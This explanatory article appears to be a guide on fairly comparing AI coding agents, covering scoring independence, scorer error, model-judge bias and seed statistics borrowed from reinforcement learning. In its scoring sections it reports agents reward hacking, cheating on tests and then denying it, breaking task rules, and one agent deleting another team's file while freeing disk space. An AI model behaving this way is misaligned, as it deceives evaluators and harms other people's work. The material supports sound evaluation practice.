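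These curves can be compared with the gain from repeated fresh attempts. The best of ten attempts beats a single further attempt with odds of ten to one, so using ten times as many tokens this way adds 400 points. Some agents improved faster than this at first, but across all tasks combined, every agent was improving more slowly by the largest budgets. On one task, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than using one long session. Comparisons with equal token budgets should therefore also set how many sessions the agents may use.

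### Products designed for wider access

A maker might object that equal restrictions handicap a product designed for wider access. An agent that reads documentation online loses more from a closed network than one that never does, and its customers may have an open network. Jain accepts that broad access can be a legitimate part of a test. The objection is sound for a claim about everyday use, but old public bugs are the wrong tasks for testing such a claim because, unlike a customer's new bug, they have published fixes that an agent could find. The evaluator can instead use private or newly written tasks and give both agents open network access.

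If the evaluator has only old public tasks, they can block network access and give both agents copies of the documentation and packages from before the fix. This removes most of the handicap of working offline, but *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* acknowledges that some issues contain links the agent may need for context.

The objection is weaker when customers restrict agents themselves. A bank that blocks most of the web needs to know how each product works under those rules, regardless of how its maker intended it to be used. Davidovich and colleagues therefore recommend testing under the buyer's own policy.

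If buyers' policies vary, the evaluator can run both agents at more than one permission level. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least nine points more than Opus 4.8 at all three levels, so which of the two scored higher did not depend on the permissions. Sol led Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points at the open level but trailed it by 0.7 points at the other two. A claim that Sol beats Grok would have to specify open access and would need more than three runs to support it.

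## Scoring the work independently of the agents and their makers

An agent should not be able to read or change the scorer that decides which trials succeeded. A person or model that scores patches should not know which agent wrote them. The organisation that does the scoring should have nothing to gain from either result.

Agents will exploit a scorer they can see, which researchers call reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Of those that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. This is a good reason to hide the tests and another reason to start each trial from a clean container.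 Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated but most would not admit it.

### From patch to score

For a bug-fixing task, the scoring goes as follows:

1. After the agent stops, software outside its container compares the code with the original and saves the differences as a patch.
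2. The evaluator applies the patch to a clean copy of the project that the agent never touched. Any edits to the test files or test settings are left out, because an agent could otherwise pass by changing the tests.
3. The scorer adds the hidden tests, runs them and records the result of each one.
4. The evaluator keeps the patch, the test output and the record of the agent's actions, so that other people can score the work again.
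5. Reviewers who do not know which agent wrote which patch check a random sample of both passes and failures.

Arjmandi separated the agents from the scoring in this way, which helped when a full disk caused 85 errors in the first round of scoring. The patches were already saved, so Arjmandi could rescore the 114 suspect trials without rerunning any agent. Arjmandi also checked that scoring the same patch twice gave the same verdict.

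Some harnesses sign their changes or leave files behind, so to keep reviewers blind, the evaluator should strip such marks from both agents' patches under the same rule. Style can still reveal which agent wrote a patch. The evaluator can check for this by asking reviewers to guess the agent behind each patch. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

### How scoring errors change the gap

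Suppose an agent's true success rate is p. The scorer rejects a share r of its correct patches (false rejections) and accepts a share f of its wrong ones (false acceptances). The observed pass rate is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − r − f).

If r and f are the same for both agents, the measured gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − f. With r = 5% and f = 15%, a true gap of five points is measured as four, and the evaluator would need about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many tasks to detect it.

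Unequal scoring errors can create a gap in scores between equally good agents. Suppose A and B both solve 50% of the tasks, and the scorer accepts every correct patch, but also 4% of A's wrong patches and 16% of B's. A scores 50 + 0.04 × 50 = 52% and B scores 58%. Low-coverage tests could have this effect if B often stops before finishing a task.

As agents solve more tasks, tests that reject correct work become a bigger problem than tests that accept wrong work. If both agents solve 90% of the tasks, false acceptance rates of 4% for one and 16% for the other create a gap of only 1.2 points, because there are few wrong patches to accept. False rejection rates of 4% and 16% would create a gap of 10.8 points.

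The blinded audit estimates these errors. Say B passes 290 of 500 tasks, or 58%, and reviewers find that 7 of 50 randomly chosen passes are wrong. If no correct patches failed, the corrected score is 58% × 43/50, or about 50%. But with a sample of 50, the correction has a standard error of about 2.6 points. An audit of that size can reveal a serious problem with the tests, but it is too imprecise to rank two agents three points apart.

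### What stronger tests did to an old leaderboard

The leaderboards of December 2024 show how unequal errors can affect a ranking. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. The researchers ran the new tests on the developers' fix and on every agent's patch that had passed the old tests. If a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the old tests had been too weak.

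In one of these tasks, a plotting library's curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed on a new one in which only an x value was missing.

Yu and colleagues also found faults in the software that read the test results. It extracted test names from the printed output and made mistakes when a name and its result were on different lines, so the scorer didn't check some tests properly. With the extra tests and the repaired software, they found that 345 patches previously counted as successes were wrong, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. The corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified.

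At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's agent was credited with solving 275 tasks (55.0%) and the agent devlo with 271 (54.2%). The corrections removed seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's, leaving both with 268. In terms of the formula, the two agents had the same true rate, and Amazon's entire 0.8-point lead arose because the old scorer accepted 3.0% of its wrong patches and 1.3% of devlo's.

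Many of the other rank changes were also between nearly level agents, so they are weak evidence of how large the errors were. The difference between seven wrong patches and three could be due to chance. The method probably also missed some errors, because it could examine only tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved. The agents are long out of date, but errors of this kind could still account for a lead of less than a point.

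### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

A patch can pass good tests and still be unwelcome in the project because it is hard to read or breaks something else. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

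The maintainers accepted 68% of those human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model accepted as often as the human developers would score 100%. On this scale the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

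METR's margin of error for the 24 points leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches. That figure's interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and the difference would be roughly 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end. The gap is real, but its size is much less certain than it looks. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after a first review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

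For a comparison of agents, it matters more whether maintainers reject one agent's work more often than another's. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, so the tests barely distinguished them. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, a difference that maintainers cared about and the tests did not show.

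Tests seemed to reject correct work only rarely. METR had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with such a patch could be as high as about 19%. OpenAI's audits, which concentrated on tasks that models failed, found many more tests that reject correct work.

Human reviewers are inconsistent. If maintainers randomly reject 32% of good patches and accept no bad ones, r is 0.32 and a true gap of ten points is measured as 6.8 points. Clear criteria should help. FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition published in June 2026, scores whether a maintainer would accept a patch. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers built the tasks, and a maintainer of the project wrote each task's rubric, or list of criteria. The criteria cover six areas, including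 whether the patch solves the problem and whether it breaks anything that worked before. Cognition sells a coding agent, so a buyer comparing that agent with a rival should look for a second scorer.

Tests suit a claim about fixing bugs, while blinded maintainers suit a claim about how much usable work an agent delivers.

### Model judges

Reviews by maintainers are expensive, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that classifies a patch as acceptable or not, or picks the better of two patches. A judge can assess qualities that tests can't, such as readability, and can process thousands of patches a day.

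A judge may favour patches from its own family of models, perhaps because their style resembles its own. Like any other unequal error, this bias distorts the comparison. If a judge accepts 16% of the wrong patches from a related agent and 4% of those from a rival, two agents that each solve half the tasks end up six points apart, as in the example above. The safest choice is a judge from a company that made neither agent. Using one judge from each agent's family can also reveal the bias. If each judge ranks the agent from its own family higher, the ranking depends on the judge, and neither result is strong evidence of which agent is better. Averaging the two results removes the bias only if both judges favour their own families equally.

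When a judge compares two patches side by side, their order can affect its choice. Suppose a judge picks the patch it reads first in 60% of pairs in which the patches are equally good. If agent A's patch always comes first, A wins 60% of those pairs. The evaluator should have the judge compare every pair in both orders and count a win only when the same patch wins both times. The share of pairs in which the verdict changes with the order shows how much the judge can be trusted on close decisions.

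Before relying on a judge, the evaluator should test it against people who do not know which agent wrote each patch. The test should measure, separately for each agent, how often the judge accepts correct patches and how often it accepts wrong ones, because a high overall rate of agreement can hide a bias toward one agent. Suppose that reviewers label 100 patches from each agent and find that half of each agent's patches are correct. The judge accepts all the correct patches, along with two of A's 50 wrong ones and eight of B's. It agrees with the reviewers on 190 of 200 patches, or 95%, but still gives B a false lead of six percentage points.

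Even 200 labelled patches are barely enough to detect scoring bias between two agents. If the scoring makes two errors on one agent's patches and eight on the other's, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.09, so an evaluator could easily dismiss a bias large enough to decide the comparison. The human labels contain errors too, so each patch needs at least two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements.

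Cheating is even harder to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspection and model judges can be unreliable at this. Efroni plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks, and an agent that uses one leaves a trace that a program can detect. This reliably measures cheating through the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

### Work that breaks the rules

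Hiding the tests does not stop an agent from breaking other rules of the task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents a program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each result on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agents could check their progress on a file of flights with known outcomes, but were not allowed to train on it. Each prediction had to depend only on the flight itself, not on others in the same batch.

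Ten of the 312 trials broke one of these rules, five for each rule, and the ten included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Without them, the best score drops from 0.829 to 0.770. Picking the best of many attempts by score alone is therefore quite likely to select one that broke the rules. The hidden flights stayed hidden, and the programs that had trained on the extra file may really have been better at predicting delays, since the file came from the same year as the hidden flights, but they had used data that the task prohibited.

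The averages changed much less, but enough to affect a close comparison. Four of the five trials that trained on the extra file came from the harness Hermes with the model GLM-5.3 Flash. Across all trials with this model, Hermes averaged 0.7427 and OpenCode 0.7417. Across only the trials that followed the rules, Hermes averaged 0.7379 and OpenCode 0.7400. An evaluator who didn't check the code would have reported Hermes ahead instead of OpenCode, although neither gap is large enough to rank the two harnesses.

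Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how every delivered program used the forbidden data, then reading each suspicious case themselves. In this experiment and a follow-up, they cleared seven cases, four of which were mistakes by the tracing software. A simpler check, flagging any trial that did much better on the practice file than on the hidden flights, would have missed two of the trials that trained on the file and excluded two that hadn't. Prevention works better than either check. An agent that can submit predictions and get back a score, but never sees the outcomes, can't train on them.

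Agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results and describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was using when asked to free up disk space.

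| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The smaller differences are uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra or as often as Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Cheating rates also vary a lot between models from the same company, so a maker's reputation is a poor guide to how often its next model will cheat.

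These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and could be much higher or lower on a coding benchmark. As a rough illustration, suppose two agents can each solve half of the tasks honestly, and that they cheat on 4.1% and 50.9% of the rest, respectively. If the scorer accepts every cheat, the agents score about 52% and 75%.

### Failures or a separate count

The evaluator has to decide what to do with the trials found to have broken the rules. Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by cheating, and agent B passes 55, 1 by cheating.

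| Treatment of the cheated passes | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60.0% | 55.0% | +5.0 |
| Drop them | 50 of 90, or 55.6% | 54 of 99, or 54.5% | +1.0 |
| Count them as failures | 50.0% | 54.0% | −4.0 |

Dropping the trials in which an agent cheated is the hardest choice to defend. Agents probably cheat most on tasks they can't solve, so dropping those trials leaves the agent that cheats more with an easier set of tasks.

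Counting cheated passes as failures makes sense for claims about products, because a customer can't use work that breaks the rules. It can also lower scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% without the cheated passes.

This treatment may underestimate what an agent can do, since an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in Jain's rerun of SWE-bench Pro. To support a claim about ability, the evaluator should block the shortcut and rerun both agents. A stern warning in the prompt is not enough. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

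Reporting cheating separately distinguishes an agent's ability from its obedience. Two agents that score 50% are not equally useful if one fails honestly and the other submits work that looks fine but breaks the rules. But readers can easily overlook a separate figure, and the agent that cheated still gets credit in the headline score. For most product comparisons, it makes sense to count cheated passes as failures in the main result and to publish each agent's cheating rate and uncorrected score next to it. Evaluators should fix the rules and detection method in advance and apply them equally to both agents, because otherwise the agent that hides its cheating better will score higher.

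### Who does the scoring

An organisation with a stake in the result can influence it without falsifying anything, for example by choosing which faults to investigate. Few evaluators are completely free of such interests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but according to Faisal it also sells private tests to AI developers. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. It had taken no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations.

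Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is too weak. It does not cover recent jobs at an AI company or pending job offers, and it cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models after a bad review. This fear is less of a problem when comparing coding agents, because anyone can buy and test most of the products.

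Disclosing an interest does not remove its effect. Publishing the patches and test results goes further, because a sceptic can then score the work again. Yu and colleagues could correct the SWE-bench leaderboards only because most of the agents' makers had published their patches, and they had to leave out agents whose makers had not. METR likewise had its maintainers review patches from runs by Epoch AI. If a company publishes a favourable score for its own agent without the patches, readers cannot check it.

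### Measuring cost independently

Costs need an independent check as much as scores do, because the token counts usually come from the harnesses, which count tokens in different ways. In August 2026, the first version of Arjmandi's paper reported cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.8 between the neutral harness (deepagents) and the makers' own harnesses. Arjmandi withdrew both figures in September, after a review found that the usage data had been misread.

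Arjmandi's software miscounted cached input tokens, which are billed at a discount. Anthropic's harness reports cached input separately from other input, so the software added the two together. It did the same for deepagents, whose input figure already included cached tokens. For a trial with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, it recorded 1,950 and charged most of the extra tokens at full price. A second fault charged some cached input twice. Together, the faults made the recorded costs for deepagents about five to eight times too high. The August version had used these figures as evidence against one explanation for the extra cost.

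Arjmandi recalculated every cost from the original records, which gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.6 with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 with GPT-5.5.

Arjmandi then compared the new estimates with the money that had left the accounts. For OpenAI, the estimate was $543 and the account had fallen by $554, a difference of 2%. For Anthropic, the estimate was $701 but the account had fallen by $989. Most of the missing $288 probably went on 58 trials that had ended without a usage record. Both harnesses had used the same Anthropic account, so nobody can tell how much of the $288 each one spent. Deepagents' cost per solved task was 0.7 times that of Anthropic's harness if Anthropic's harness spent all of it, and 2.3 times if deepagents did. A separate account for each harness would have shown how much each one spent.

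## What reinforcement learning learned from comparisons with few seeds

Even with sound tasks, a frozen environment and independent scoring, an agent's results can vary by chance from run to run. Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem years before coding agents existed, and much of the current advice on repeating runs comes from them.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The program acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives rewards for doing well, and adjusts itself to earn more. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Here it determines the network's initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the random actions the program tries in order to explore, and chance events in the environment. Early luck affects everything the program experiences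 later, so two seeds can produce programs of very different skill. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that on a simulated hovering task, five training runs with the same seed had identical learning curves, while the curves of five runs with different seeds spread apart, even though the environment's own seed stayed fixed.

### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, as if comparing two algorithms. The two learning curves were far apart, and a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, gave p = 0.0016. This was only one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that a false difference can occur but not how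 often.

The choice of code mattered too. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of TRPO with the same settings and five seeds each. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the original code scored 2,674 and OpenAI's version scored 2,828, a gap well within the noise. On HalfCheetah, the same two versions scored 1,939 and 205. A researcher could therefore make a new algorithm look much better or worse on HalfCheetah by choosing which version of TRPO to compare it with.

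The choice of environment could also decide the winner. Another algorithm, DDPG, beat TRPO on HalfCheetah by about 5,040 to 1,250 but lost on Hopper by about 1,630 to 2,970.

Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven earlier papers had reported. Most reported between three and nine, and two averaged only their best runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the best two runs out of five is expected to be 0.83 standard deviations above the true mean, or about four points too high when the standard deviation is five points.

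### What small samples do to statistical tests

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two groups of five seeds, both running the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah, and found a statistically significant difference. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. A bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, excluding zero.

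At the usual significance threshold, a test comparing an algorithm with itself should give a false positive, a significant difference where none exists, 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues measured the actual rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counting how often each test gave a significant result. With five runs per group, the false positive rate was about 10% for the bootstrap and slightly more than 5% for Welch's test.

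The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples with replacement from the observed runs. Five runs seldom include the extremes, so the new samples vary too little. Unlike a t-test, the bootstrap also does not account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few values. For bell-shaped scores, these two faults make the interval about a quarter too narrow, which would give a false positive rate of about 12%.

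Small samples also miss real differences. In a second example, two variants of DDPG differed by 1,382 points over five seeds, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. Colas and colleagues calculated that if the true difference was that large, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% with ten. With ten seeds, they found a significant difference (p = 0.0037). But the 51% depends on a gap measured with five seeds. Jarmak warns that power calculated from an observed gap mostly restates the p-value, so evaluators should calculate it from the smallest difference that matters.

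A small pilot study can also underestimate how much results vary between runs. In one example from Colas and colleagues, ordinary bad luck in a five-run pilot would lead a researcher to plan for seven seeds when the comparison needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs.

Their later paper, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), tested six statistical methods on simulated scores and on 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. The table shows how often Welch's test detected a true difference between sets of scores with bell-shaped distributions.

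| Seeds per algorithm | Difference of 0.5 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |

The two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, differed by 0.93 standard deviations, so a typical study with five seeds would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

Colas and colleagues also found that rank-based tests produced many false positives when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric, and that adding seeds made the problem worse. Textbooks often suggest these tests when scores do not follow a bell curve. Colas and colleagues instead recommend Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 0.05, and they advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs.

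### How far practice has improved

Reporting improved in some ways. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) notes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has asked for a reproducibility checklist since 2019, and that more researchers share their code and use common implementations. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues popularised better interval methods for small numbers of runs. But according to *Open RL Benchmark*, research code often goes unmaintained after publication, and researchers still rarely repeat published results thoroughly.

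Reporting of uncertainty changed less. In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) examined 29 conference papers from 2022 on training several agents to cooperate. Only 31% gave any measure of spread, compared with 33.8% of earlier papers. With 29 papers, the drop is too small to be meaningful, but the figures show no sign of the improvement that years of warnings should have produced.

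In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that the main obstacle to rigorous comparison is the computation it requires. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on each of 14 simple environments, treated the results as ground truth, and simulated smaller studies by sampling from them. They concluded that bootstrap intervals were unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per environment and that identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Finding the best of these eight is harder than comparing two agents, because several of the algorithms were nearly equal. Jordan and colleagues suggest that researchers make weaker claims about rankings and spend more effort on controlled experiments that explain why an algorithm works.

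Papers from 2026 show both good and bad practice. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every variant on the same 50 seeds and reports intervals for the paired differences. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), in which language models design new algorithms, still uses three seeds for some results. On one task, a car either climbs a hill and scores about −130, or fails and scores −200. One algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds because two of them failed. Over ten seeds, eight succeeded and the average was −144.9. If the true success rate is 80%, at least two of three seeds will fail about one time in ten.

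*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives the number of seeds that each of two methods needs. For 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, it is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ², or about 15.7 × σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. With a standard deviation of five points, a five-point gain needs 16 seeds, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain 99. Many published gains are about two points, yet "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds".

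### Where the comparison with coding agents holds

The mistakes Henderson and colleagues described have close counterparts in tests of coding agents. An unreported harness version can change a score, much as the choice of TRPO implementation did, and a benchmark can favour one agent, as HalfCheetah favoured DDPG. Single runs are still common, and a company can publish the best of several. If an agent's reruns have a standard deviation of three points, the best of five will be about 3.5 points above its average.

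Repeating runs does not correct a misleading design in either field. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared a network with memory to one without in a small maze where the agent had to find a ball. The network with memory won by 25 points over 30 seeds. But each attempt had a time limit, and a network with memory can count its steps. When a network of the same size but without memory received the step number as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory. The original lead was statistically solid, but most of it came from knowing how many steps had passed.

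### Trained once and tested many times

Reinforcement-learning studies and coding-agent comparisons differ most in what they repeat. A reinforcement-learning study usually trains a new program for each seed, because its claim is about the training method. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare the method to a subspecies of rat and each trained program to one animal. In these terms, a test of two coding agents sends one rat from each subspecies through the maze repeatedly. The reruns show how consistent each agent is, but not how other agents trained by the same method would perform.

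Comparing finished coding agents rather than training methods removes a large source of variation. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, only about a quarter of the variance in the measured gap came from replaying the finished networks. Detecting a five-point difference between the two training methods required 43 seeds, whereas the same figures imply that detecting one between two particular finished networks on the same mazes would take about 11 replays of each. Seed counts from reinforcement learning can therefore be far too high for coding agents.

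A trained agent's scores still vary from one test to the next. *Let's Play Again* (2019) tested trained Atari agents repeatedly and found that their score distributions differed widely, enough to affect which agent a researcher would select. Such repeated testing is the closest parallel in reinforcement learning to rerunning a coding agent.

A company that claims its new training method produces better coding agents cannot ignore variation between training runs, although a buyer can, since every customer gets the same trained model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a language model's accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three training seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or method that the study tested. Changing only the seed may miss most of the variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined three draws of training data with eight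 seeds in each of three settings. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the data draw and other differences between runs.

### Pass or fail, on hundreds of tasks

Rewards in reinforcement learning can take almost any value, so researchers have to estimate their spread from the runs themselves. A coding trial usually passes or fails, so if it passes with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. If the trials in a run are independent, the standard deviation of the pass rate across reruns of 500 tasks is at most √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. This limit does not hold when an outage affects many trials at once.

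A single pass or fail contains little information. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a ten-point difference takes 11 seeds when the score is the share of 64 mazes solved, but 93 when the score is only whether the network learned the task. Replaying the saved networks changed that pass-or-fail result for 8 of 30 runs. Coding benchmarks avoid most of this problem by averaging many tasks. Their averages also roughly follow a bell curve, whereas reinforcement-learning scores, with one per seed, may fall into two clusters, as with the car on the hill.

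Reinforcement-learning benchmarks typically have a few dozen games at most, and Henderson and colleagues used four environments. Researchers mostly treated these as fixed and focused on variation between seeds. A single pass over a coding benchmark with hundreds of tasks already averages out much of the variation between runs, so the choice of tasks may be the larger source of uncertainty in a claim about programming in general. With Reveron-Fonseca's mazes, estimating the gap to within five points required 21 seeds for the 64 test mazes but 178 for mazes in general, and testing on more mazes would have been better than adding seeds.

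### Which rules transfer

Evaluators of coding agents should adopt reinforcement learning's rules for running and reporting experiments almost unchanged. They should fix the number of runs in advance, report all of them, and state which code and settings they used. They should also run a pilot to measure how much results vary between reruns of the agents under test, because a figure borrowed from another model or benchmark may be badly wrong.

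The advice on statistical tests needs more care when applied to coding agents. The warning against bootstrapping small samples applies to five run scores but not to 500 task results. Welch's test treats the two groups as unrelated, so it loses the advantage of having both agents attempt the same tasks.

Using five seeds became a habit in reinforcement learning without any calculation to support it, and there is nothing special about five runs for coding agents either. Suppose the smallest difference that matters is three points. If reruns have a standard deviation of five points, five runs of each agent will detect that difference just over 10% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, they will detect it 77% of the time. Both figures apply only to the tasks tested.

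## Measuring how much identical runs differ

An evaluator can measure run variation by rerunning each configuration and counting the tasks whose outcome changes between runs. These reruns also serve as a control, because a difference between two agents means little if two runs of one agent differ just as much.

### Why reruns differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

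exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four candidate tokens. The token with the highest score has a 45% chance at T = 2, 64% at T = 1 and 87% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%. The formula doesn't work at exactly zero, so most software treats temperature 0 as an instruction to pick the highest-scoring token every time.

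The scores themselves can also change between identical requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so the result of a request depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, since a server that processes exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same results. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other people's requests can even affect which parts process a token.

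The changes in the scores are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab made the order of the additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

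Runs of coding agents also vary because the agents use tools. If a project's tests take about a minute and the harness stops commands after 60 seconds, the model might receive a test report in one run and a time-out message in the next. Retries, live web pages and the time of day can also change the model's input.

Small differences grow because everything the model writes or reads becomes part of its input for the next step. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two temperature-0 trials of a task to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. The first 93 tokens were identical. The model then wrote that it would "search for" the class in one trial and "check" the source code in the other. In the first trial, it guessed the file and searched only there, and later put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

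### What a seed or temperature 0 can fix

A random seed fixes the random draws, and if the model, input, software and order of the arithmetic are also the same, the model produces the same tokens. With a hosted model, the evaluator controls only some of these conditions. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its interfaces, promises only a "best effort" to repeat a reply for a given seed. The replies can include a fingerprint of the server's configuration, which lets an evaluator record when the configuration changes. A user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI's newer Responses interface has no seed setting.

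Seeds work least well for long outputs, which coding agents usually produce. Microsoft warns that even with a seed, results are generally less repeatable when a request allows longer replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examined thousands of replies from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds and found differences at only a small number of token positions. But even rare differences are likely to occur somewhere in a long trial. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, a trial of 50,000 tokens would have a 99% chance of diverging.

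Temperature 0 removes the random draw but not other sources of variation. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, has a simulated user who gives feedback only after an agent's first attempt fails. The first attempts with and without this user are therefore reruns of the same configuration. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail with the model M2.7, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5. On one project, GLM-5's pass rate was 60% in one run and 25% in the other. Some models don't offer the setting. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user requests.

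An evaluator with a private server can make the model's replies fully repeatable, but generating them takes longer. Thinking Machines Lab's method took 42 seconds to produce a set of replies that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. Even then, the timing of the agent's tools can vary.

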